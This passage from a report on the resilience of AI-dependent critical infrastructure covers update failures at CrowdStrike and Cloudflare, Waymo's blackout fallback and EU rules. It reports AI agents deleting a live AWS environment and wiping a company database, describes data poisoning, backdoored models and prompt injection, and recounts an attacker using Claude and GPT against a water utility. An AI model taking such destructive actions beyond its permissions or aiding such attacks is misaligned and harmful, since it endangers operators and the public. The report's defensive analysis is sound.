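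Microsoft's certification tests would not have caught the problem, because CrowdStrike submits each version of the program with the data files current at the time, and the July file came later. Customers who had tested the program thoroughly before installing it were no better protected. An operator who wants a version that does not change therefore has to keep the data files unchanged as well as the program. For an AI component, that includes its settings, its written instructions and any documents it reads.

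### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out unwanted visitors. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can use the scores to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses to make this prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network, because bots change tactics quickly.

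According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the access permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The query that built the feature file then also read a second set of tables, so it listed features more than once. The software that routes traffic accepted at most 200 features and crashed when the longer list arrived. Within half an hour, visitors to customers' sites were getting error pages.

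The symptoms misled the engineers into suspecting an attack. Only part of the database had received the change, so each new file might be good or bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. The engineers stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had an old, correct one in place by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

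An ordinary database query produced the bad file, and ordinary software handled it badly. The model made no mistake, but it was the reason Cloudflare had a channel that could change its whole network within minutes. Any learned component that needs constantly fresh data is likely to have a similar channel. Cloudflare does not explain how the feature list passed the limit of 200. The model normally used about 60 features, and Cloudflare writes that the list "more than" doubled, but twice 60 is only 120.

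Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real people. In a control room, this second kind of failure could last much longer, because operators may take a steady zero to mean that the model has detected nothing.

ThousandEyes lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services the outage disrupted. None of these is an essential service, but Cloudflare also checks the identity of people logging in to other organisations' applications, and most of those logins failed until engineers found a way around the fault at 13:05. Vint Cerf had warned the year before of a similar failure, in which a system works perfectly but nobody can get into it.

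### Five controls on updates

| Control | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Would have stopped the file after the first machines crashed | Would have worked only if it covered the feature file | Faults that appear late or on unusual machines |
| Input limits | A check for the missing value would have prevented the crash | A limit existed, but exceeding it caused the crash | Wrong values inside the limits |
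| Fixed versions | Would have kept the previous data file | Would have kept the previous feature list | Security holes and drift that an update would correct |
| Automatic rollback | Had to work on a computer that could not start | Could have restored the old file in minutes | Physical actions already taken |
| Operator consent | Would have let customers wait | Impractical for a file that changes every few minutes | Faults the operator has no means of detecting |

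Cloudflare was introducing its database change gradually, but the database's output went everywhere at once, so a change on a few machines broke the whole network. A staged release has to cover the changed component's output as well as the component itself.

The size of the first stage matters too. Suppose a vendor supplies 10,000 pump controllers and sends an update to 100 of them first. If the fault crashes every machine, the other 9,900 are safe. If it affects only one controller in 500, the chance that the first 100 include an affected one is

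1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

With 1,000 controllers in the first stage, the chance rises to about 86 percent. The vendor can do better by choosing the first 100 to include every pump model and every operating region. Waiting longer between stages also helps, though no reasonable wait would reveal a forecasting error that appears only in a heatwave. A grid operator with a single demand model can't stage the release machine by machine, but it can run the new version beside the old one and switch over in mild weather.

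Software that limits its inputs also needs a rule for handling those that exceed the limits. Cloudflare's software could have kept using the last good file and alerted the staff. Some dangerous inputs also look harmless. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a cleanup job at Cloudflare that was supposed to remove unused blocks of internet addresses. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks, and it withdrew about 1,100, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. The outage lasted six hours. Limiting the size of the change would have protected better than checking the value. If no job could remove more than one percent of the blocks without approval, this one would have stopped after about 44.

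A rollback mechanism has to work even when the updated component fails. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, customers' computers crashed at every restart, so a person had to attend to each one. A small, separate program could count failed starts and load the previous file after the second failure. Rolling back the software won't close a valve that the faulty version has opened, so the operator also needs a procedure for returning the equipment to a safe state.

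CrowdStrike has since added several of these controls. Falcon now checks the number of inputs, the tests try a specific value in every field, and new data files go to successively larger groups of machines. Customers can choose where and when to install these files. The simplest way for an infrastructure operator to use that choice is to refuse changes at critical times, such as the hours before a market deadline. EPEX SPOT installed its 2024 upgrade during those hours.

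### When to patch before testing

Consent and testing delay an update, which may be urgent because attackers already know about the flaw it fixes. AI has made this conflict worse by finding software flaws faster. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that frontier models have found thousands of vulnerabilities within a few months, so administrators have more patches to install and less time to prepare each one.

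In November 2026, a series of outages hit large American organisations within a week. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration interrupted radar data and communications with aircraft and led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and attributed the outages to companies patching on a much larger scale than before.

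Clayton's explanation is plausible, but the technical accounts do not clearly support it. According to Haranas, Microsoft blamed a capacity upgrade and a hidden bug, while the contractor L3Harris blamed the aviation outage on an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither cause is obviously a hurried security patch. Nobody has blamed an AI agent for any of these outages.

An operator can estimate whether a day of testing is worth the delay. Testing pays if

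*f* × *c* × (cost of an outage) > *q* × (cost of an attack),

where *f* is the chance that the patch is faulty, *c* is the share of faults that the test would catch, and *q* is the chance that an attacker uses the hole during the extra day. Suppose one patch in 100 is faulty, the test catches 80 percent of faults, and an outage costs £1 million. The test is then worth £8,000. If an attack would cost £5 million and *q* is one in 1,000, the delay costs £5,000, so the operator should test first. But if attackers are already using the hole against exposed devices and *q* is one in 50, the delay costs £100,000 and the patch should go in at once.

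The operator can also reduce *q* directly by disconnecting the device from the internet, which leaves time for a proper test. For controllers in power and water systems, this is often the best first step.

### When an AI agent makes the change

The best-known outage involving an AI agent hit Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 and lasted 13 hours. Its cause is disputed. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

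Amazon calls this inaccurate and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured access role. It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in a single region, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It also acknowledged to the newspaper that AI tools were involved, but called this a coincidence.

Both accounts can be true, since the wrong permissions made the deletion possible and the agent may still have chosen to delete. A human engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but would perhaps have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it. According to The Decoder, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible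 safeguard under either explanation.

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

Outside Amazon, a coding agent reportedly destroyed a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. That count can't give a failure rate without the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Neither the Amazon service nor the wiped database was an essential service, so the evidence that an agent's change could interrupt power or water is still indirect.

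Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a mistake and intervene. The agent therefore has to start with an account that cannot delete live systems, a backup that this account cannot reach, and approval from someone other than the engineer who assigned the task. An agent's changes should also go through the same staged release as any other update, because an agent can write a faulty file as easily as a person can.

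### Tampering with what the AI learns and reads

An attacker who can't reach the machinery may still be able to change the data used to train or run an AI component. Training data is one target. Suppose a demand model is trained on 1,000 days of readings, including 20 very hot days when demand was 10,000 megawatts. If someone lowers those 20 readings by 10 percent, the average over all 1,000 days falls by only 20 megawatts, which a routine check would probably miss. But the model learns the wrong demand for every very hot day in its training data. The operator can look for such changes by comparing the training data with meter records held elsewhere and by checking the extreme days separately.

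An attacker might instead alter the finished model. A tampered model can behave normally until it receives a particular input, so a clean test record is much weaker evidence against tampering than against accidents. The 3/*n* rule assumes failures occur at random, but an attacker chooses when they occur. Thapa and colleagues list persistent hidden backdoors among the possible results of a compromised AI supply chain. A vendor's digital signature doesn't help if the tampering happened before the vendor signed the file. The operator can also run each new version on a private set of cases and ask the vendor to explain any recommendation that has changed.

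Documents are easier to change than models because more people can edit them. An assistant that looks things up in manuals will present an altered voltage limit in the same way as a correct one. Adding a document to the assistant's library should therefore need the same approval as changing an operating procedure.

Inputs can also contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and outside documents in the form of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A contractor's maintenance report could include a sentence that a human would overlook but the model would treat as an order. Filters catch some of these hidden instructions. Limiting the agent's powers is a stronger defence, because an agent that reads outside text but cannot operate equipment can do only limited harm. Thapa and colleagues call this approach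 "bounded deployment", and their version includes narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes and human approval at set points.

The firmest boundary is a one-way gateway, a device that lets data leave the OT network but has no path back in. The power station can send its readings to an AI service in another country, and even an attacker who controls that service cannot use the connection to reach a turbine. The gateway implements in hardware what CISA and its partners advised in December 2025. However, the supplier can no longer maintain equipment remotely, updates have to come in by another route, and the AI can't control anything. The gateway also can't prevent a person from reading a false recommendation on a screen and carrying it out by hand.

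### AI in real attacks on water and power

The clearest case so far is a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown attacker, already inside the utility's business network, used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that linked the business and OT networks, identified it as important and searched for a way in. The login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

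Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion. It concludes that the AI used known techniques and added no new ability to attack industrial systems, but cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Dragos sells network monitoring to industrial companies and recommends monitoring as part of the defence, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The timing still supports the advice, because an operator who reviews security logs once a week discovers an intrusion three and a half days late on average. That is too late if the attacker needs only hours to find the OT network.

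In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that regulate pumps, valves and motors (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts imitated ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, but did not report any disruption caused by the scripts.

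Other attacks in 2026 did cause disruption, but there is no public proof that AI was involved. TechRadar reports a July attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, and Drives & Controls (2026) reports attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials advised people to boil their water. It also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider supply.

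These attacks and the AI-generated scripts both involved industrial controllers, but that is weak evidence that the same people were responsible, and the agencies did not name the attackers behind the scripts. These attacks may not have required AI. The Hacker News (2026) describes a group that mostly connects to controllers left exposed to the internet. The group has been attacking infrastructure since 2023, and in October 2026 it was linked to tampering with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets.

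### Tests of AI attack planning

The security company Frenos reports that, in a controlled test, it gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts.

The other results were much lower. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32 percent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best American one succeeded in 5 percent and the best foreign one in 36 percent. The 36 percent figure may matter most to defenders, because the developer of a downloaded model can't monitor its use or close an attacker's account. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or a refusal to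 help.

A plan is also only part of an attack. The models started with information that a real attacker would have to collect, and they did not have to get past an alert security team. However, Frenos used a fairly simple set-up and thinks better tools would have raised the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports a separate test in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

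Both the tests and the real cases show that AI reduces the skill and time an attacker needs, but the weaknesses being exploited are old. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise operators to list all their controllers, take them off the internet, set passwords, install security updates after testing them, and watch for commands that arrive outside maintenance hours. They also recommend one-way gateways, where appropriate, for sending out records of past readings. None of these measures depends on knowing whether the attacker used AI. However, small utilities may struggle to afford them, and attackers who once ignored a small waterworks as too much trouble may now consider it worth attacking.

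### Nayara Energy and the loss of a foreign supplier

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries and thousands of filling stations. A few days later, Microsoft cut off its access to services including Outlook and Teams. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

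The dispute concerned office software with no AI component, not the refinery's control systems, but it shows how an operator can lose a supplier. An American company withdrew a service in India after a decision in Brussels, so a map that listed only the supplier's home country and the location of its servers would not have shown the risk. The "country" entry should cover every place whose laws could make the supplier stop. The interruption was also sudden. After a faulty update, the operator can usually return to an older version, but when a supplier closes an account, the operator may lose that version and its own data too.

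A supplier could switch off a hosted AI model just as easily. If a grid operator's demand forecast came from a foreign company's servers, the company could stop the forecasts immediately by closing the account, and the operator would have no copy of the model to run.

### What the alternatives cost

An operator can run the software on its own computers, keep a second supplier ready, or negotiate better contract terms. Each protection is worth its price if

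yearly cost < *p* × (1 − *s*) × loss,

where *p* is the yearly chance of a withdrawal and *s* is the share of withdrawals in which the protection fails too. The table applies this to an invented utility that would lose €2 million if its forecasting supplier withdrew. All the figures are illustrative.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Share of withdrawals in which it fails | Worth buying if the yearly chance exceeds | What it fails to cover |
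|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | €250,000 | 10% | 14% | Missing updates, local power cuts, war |
| Second supplier, same country | €100,000 | 60% | 12.5% | Sanctions or export rules that bind both |
| Second supplier, another country | €120,000 | 20% | 7.5% | Cloud services, models or data that both use |
| Contract terms | €10,000 | 80% | 2.5% | Sanctions, bankruptcy, slow courts |

Almost any operator can afford useful contract terms, such as a notice period, the right to export data, and permission to keep running the last version after the contract ends. But no contract can oblige a supplier to break the law, and an operator that needs a forecast tomorrow can't wait two weeks for a court to enforce its rights.

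If the yearly chance of withdrawal is 10 percent, the second supplier in another country has the largest net benefit, €40,000 a year. It costs €120,000 and reduces expected losses by €160,000. Contract terms have a net benefit of €30,000, while local hosting would cost more than it saves. But if losing the forecast could cause a blackout costing €20 million, local hosting would be worthwhile even at a 1.4 percent yearly chance of withdrawal, so the operator should estimate the loss carefully before comparing prices.

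A backup supplier often shares hidden dependencies with the first. The Cloudflare outage disrupted both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a utility that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Haranas reports that Microsoft's outage in November 2026 affected the same two companies. The bill of materials for each supplier should list the cloud services that supplier depends on.

"Local hosting" may mean only that the servers are inside the country. If a foreign company owns them, they may satisfy a rule about where data is stored, but the company can still close the account. Only software that runs without the supplier's permission protects against that. Local servers are also exposed to the country's physical dangers. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work elsewhere. In October, a fault in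 an underground cable cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, which disrupted services at banks, courts and hospitals. Google also found an error in the logic of an industrial controller at the site.

A local copy of a model slowly goes out of date once the updates stop. If demand grew as fast as it has in Texas, forecasts based only on old data would still be less than one percent too low after six months. The local copy therefore gives the operator several months to find a replacement, provided that the licence allows the copy to run and its weather data supplier is still willing to provide the data.

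## Keep people and fallbacks able to take over

A local copy of a forecasting model is useful only if staff know when to switch to it and how to run it. The same is true of any other fallback. It can look complete in the manual and still fail the first time staff need it.

### What a working fallback needs

Suppose a grid operator's fallback for its AI demand forecast is a formula based on last week's demand and today's temperature. The formula is easy to write, but the operator also needs the six things in the table.

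| What the fallback needs | In this example | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger | Staff switch when the forecast has been 5 percent out for an hour | The manual says to switch "if the forecast seems unreliable", and nobody wants to decide |
| A safe intermediate state | The operator holds extra reserve during the switch | Staff keep using the last forecast, which was fine at noon but is too low for the evening |
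| Current data | The formula uses today's temperature | It reads the same frozen feed as the AI |
| Enough capacity | An engineer can produce a forecast in 30 minutes | The scheduling program needs one every five minutes |
| Trained people | Someone on every shift has used the formula this year | The only person who understood it has retired |
| A tested way back | Both forecasts run side by side for a day before staff return to the AI | Staff reconnect the AI, and it starts from old readings |

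Simple arithmetic can show in advance that a fallback lacks capacity. At NATS, for example, staff entering flight plans by hand could handle less than a tenth of what the software typically processed at busy times. The safe intermediate state is harder to get right because it usually has a time limit. A water pump can stop for ten minutes while the tower supplies the town, but not for a day. The manual should state the limit and what happens when it is reached.

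### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other cars to swerve around them. AI was directly involved, because the taxis drive themselves, but they were held up mainly by waiting for human help.

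Waymo's vehicles treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a vehicle is unsure, it may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. The assistant gives advice but does not steer.

Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, reports that the first signals failed around noon and that its vehicles had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal. The assistants fell behind, and some vehicles waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.

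Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it is unknown how many the backlog caused. Waymo adds in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

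The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, which fits Waymo's percentage. City officials say at least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, an average of about two for each of the 829 vehicles.

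### Where Waymo's fallback was weak

Waymo suspended the service late, about 55 minutes after the requests surged. The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, gives two reasons. Waymo's procedure was to get passengers to their destinations before pausing, and its decision depended partly on the power company's estimates of when electricity would return, which were too optimistic.

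Standing still was also a poor way for the vehicles to wait for help. Stopping for half a minute on a quiet street protects the passenger, but stopping for ten minutes at a busy junction can hold up an ambulance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, says several of them design their vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling off the road, if they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. Vehicles need to do the same when the connection works but the assistant is slow to answer.

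The city also had trouble reaching the company. Its emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one hold lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's incident response manager told the hearing that the communication delay was unacceptable.

Recovery had its own problems. Waymo's facilities had begun to lose power at around 3 pm, so the outage affected both the streets and the places the vehicles were supposed to go. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately.

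Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles there more context and reduces the number of requests. The company also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems. It would not say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

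The regional marking addresses the cause, but it also removes a human check that Waymo originally wanted in these conditions. The company introduced these checks during its early deployment and says it is now adapting them to a larger fleet. Whether the change is safe depends on how often the assistants corrected the vehicles. If they approved nearly every proposed crossing, the check added little except delay.

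An assistant can also make things worse. Markey's office cites US crash investigators' finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. Waymo says its vehicles can reject such advice, but this one did not.

A fix for dark traffic lights would not have prevented two later disruptions, which had other causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Tow trucks had to remove them, so even a vehicle that stops safely can become a problem if it has to wait long enough. In November, flooded streets trapped several vehicles, and Waymo paused the service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

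### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of busy helpers is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request / 60.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles normally makes 50 requests an hour for human help, and each takes two minutes to handle. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, or enough for about two helpers. If every vehicle makes six requests an hour during a blackout, the fleet makes 6,000 requests an hour and needs 200 helpers, even though each request still takes two minutes.

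Suppose the company has 20 helpers on duty, enough for about 12 times the normal workload. Together they can answer 600 requests an hour, so each vehicle gets an answer once every 100 minutes. In that time, it drives for eight minutes, gets help for two and waits for 90. At any moment, about 80 vehicles are driving, 20 are getting help and 900 are waiting.

The queue also builds quickly. If the blackout affects the whole fleet at once and the requests come at random, about 430 vehicles will stop within five minutes and about 850 within 20. A manager who needs ten minutes to understand the problem will be too late, so the first response has to be automatic.

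A simple alert could go off when the fleet makes 15 requests in any fixed five-minute period. The normal average is about four, and random variation would cause a false alarm only about three times a year. In the blackout, the fleet would reach 15 requests in less than ten seconds. Even if only 100 vehicles were affected, reaching 15 would take little more than a minute. The alert could stop new trips and direct waiting vehicles to pull over where they can.

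| Response to the blackout | Helpers needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 200 |
| Cut each answer to 30 seconds | 50 |
| Let one answer cover ten vehicles at the same junction | 20 |
| Keep only 100 vehicles in service | 20 |

These figures are averages, so the company needs spare helpers for busy moments. Hiring 200 people would leave nearly all of them idle on a normal day. Letting one answer cover ten vehicles is much cheaper, but a wrong answer then reaches all ten. Reducing the fleet avoids that risk but also reduces service.

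Waymo's actual staffing may leave little room for a surge in requests. The company reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. At the invented two minutes per request, they could answer 2,100 requests an hour, or fewer than one per vehicle. The number on duty during the blackout may have been different. To judge the spare capacity, an outsider would also need to know how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office.

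### What happens when people have to take over

Even when there are enough staff to take over, they can be slow to notice that the automation they supervise has failed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. The participants had to prevent conflicts, in which aircraft come too close to each other. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, while for the others it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided what to do. In both groups, the automation missed six of 30 conflicts.

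Participants with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation missed. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile minimum separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they caught, and the more automated version reduced workload only slightly, if at all. The odds of catching a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower for each one-point rise in a participant's workload on a ten-point scale, and 1.4 times lower for each one-point rise in fatigue.

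The study used conventional automation and student participants, so the exact delay will not apply to an AI assistant used by experienced controllers. But the finding about workload matters for any fallback, because a failure usually gives people more work just when they have to take over.

Good support can reduce that burden. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Participants whose system prioritised the alarms made fewer errors and kept the reactor from overheating for longer than those without this help. Error rates did not differ significantly in the two easier scenarios. The researchers compared many measures, so some differences could be due to chance, but sorting alarms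 plausibly helps most when there are too many to read. This comparison did not involve AI.

Some forms of explanation help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people managing uninhabited vehicles were better at deciding when to use automated advice if the system was more transparent about that advice. Telling them how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy, speed or workload. Some earlier studies found that graded warnings helped when participants also had another task, as control room staff often do. An operator should therefore test an explanation on people who are as busy as they would be in a real emergency.

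There is less evidence from real control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision aids in use in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and leaves them in full control. This is a sensible place to start because operators usually have time to compare the plans, but the description does not show whether their decisions improved.

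### Accepting bad advice and losing skill

People can accept wrong advice from a system on the first day they use it, even with their skills intact. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 45.5 percent when they were wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

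The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, probably far more than staff would tolerate in a product they used every day, so the percentages should not be applied to a control room. But experience only reduced the problem, so requiring a senior operator to approve each action is not enough.

People lose manual skill more slowly, when they stop practising a task because the machine does it. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they cannot show how quickly skills decline. The 12-second delay in the air traffic simulation appeared within a single session and more likely reflects reduced attention than lost skill.

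An operator can measure overreliance and skill loss separately by giving staff ten cases without AI and ten comparable cases with wrong AI advice. Suppose they get nine right alone but only five right with the bad advice. The four extra errors are due to overreliance. If they get only seven right alone a year later, they have probably lost some skill too. Practising without the AI should help with lost skill. To reduce overreliance, staff could write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, or train with occasional wrong recommendations.

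Neither problem means people are better off without support. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, that found more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but makes people worse at taking over. The evidence that AI advice helps is encouraging but less direct. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with an advising agent and 6.83 without it. These figures measure people's confidence, not how well they would manage the extra drones.

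Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose operators working alone choose the best action 80 percent of the time. With AI advice, they do so 95 percent of the time when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. If *r* is the share of advice that is right, the AI helps when

0.95*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) > 0.8,

or when *r* is above two-thirds. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time raises their success rate to 90.5 percent. But if it is right only half the time in storms, it lowers their success rate in storms to 72.5 percent. Switching it off before storms would avoid that loss and give staff regular practice at working without it.

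### How often to hold drills

A fallback can break without anyone noticing because nobody is using it. If hidden faults appear at random and each drill finds and repairs them, the share of time that the fallback is broken is roughly

time between drills / (2 × average time between faults).

If a fallback develops a fault once every five years on average and is drilled yearly, it will be broken about 10 percent of the time. Monthly drills reduce this to less than 1 percent. An operator willing to accept 2 percent needs a drill about every ten weeks.

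People may need practice more often than the equipment needs testing. If five teams share the shifts and each practises every six months, the operator needs ten drills a year, about one every five weeks. The six-month interval is a starting guess. If a team takes much longer to switch over than it did last time, it should practise more often.

| When | Drill | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | A program starts the fallback and checks the age of its data | Find frozen feeds and expired logins |
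| Every five weeks, with a different team | Staff run the service on the fallback for an hour at a quiet time, then switch back | Practise manual work and the return to normal |
| Twice a year | Staff face a simulated surge with an unfamiliar cause and some wrong AI advice | Test the trigger, the capacity and overreliance |
| Once a year | Suppliers and emergency services join a full exercise | Test hotlines, overrides and the order of recovery |
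| After a major change | Staff repeat the drills that the change affects | Find limits that the service has outgrown |

The last row matters for a growing service. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages, but an operator that doubles its fleet should recalculate how many helpers it needs before the next emergency. The surge drill should run in a simulator to avoid blocking real streets. Smart Cities Dive quotes a proposal to require robotaxi companies to take part in simulations of different emergencies.

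If the operator records only that a drill was completed, no one can tell from the record whether the fallback is getting better or worse. The operator should record measurements and compare them with targets set beforehand.

| Measure | Evidence from real disruptions | Target for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first warning to a safe response | About 55 minutes from Waymo's surge to its suspension | One minute |
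| Share of normal service sustained | About 7.5 percent for manual flight plans at NATS | 10 percent, or 100 vehicles |
| How long the fallback can last | Some Waymo vehicles ran out of power on 4 July | Longer than the longest expected outage |
| Longest wait for an emergency caller | At least 53 minutes at Waymo | 30 seconds |
| Time to return to normal | Waymo resumed most service the next day | Four hours after power returns |

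The target for callers comes from San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who contrasted the wait of more than 50 minutes with the 30 seconds required by a new state law. The other targets are illustrative. The share of service sustained needs particular care, because 10 percent may be enough for taxis but not for a hospital's water. The operator should decide which customers come first and check that the fallback can supply them.

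The people who will use a fallback in an emergency should be the ones who test it. After the 4 July disruption, San Francisco's mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A company engineer who knows the robotaxi may move it at the first attempt, so it is more useful to test whether a firefighter who has never used the override can clear the road with it at night.

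## Meet legal duties and oversee services across borders

Regulators can require an operator to test its AI, keep records and report incidents. But their powers mostly stop at their own borders, and an algorithmic pipeline may run through several countries.

Suppose a grid operator in the European Union uses an AI switching assistant like the one in the invented safety case. A German equipment vendor sells the assistant under its own name. The assistant relies on an American developer's general-purpose language model, which runs on a hosting company's servers in Britain. A week after the developer updates the model, the assistant recommends opening the wrong line. The control room accepts the advice, and 60,000 customers lose power for three hours. No one is injured, and there is no sign of an attack.

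### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. One group is AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A chatbot that answers customers' billing questions for a power company is not in this group, because it has no safety function.

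The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this group, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, so older guides give the wrong dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in the Act's text.

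The requirements will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off applies to each type and model, so a vendor that sells one controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the requirements. It is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a state-owned grid operator, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

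### Forecast, assistant and controller

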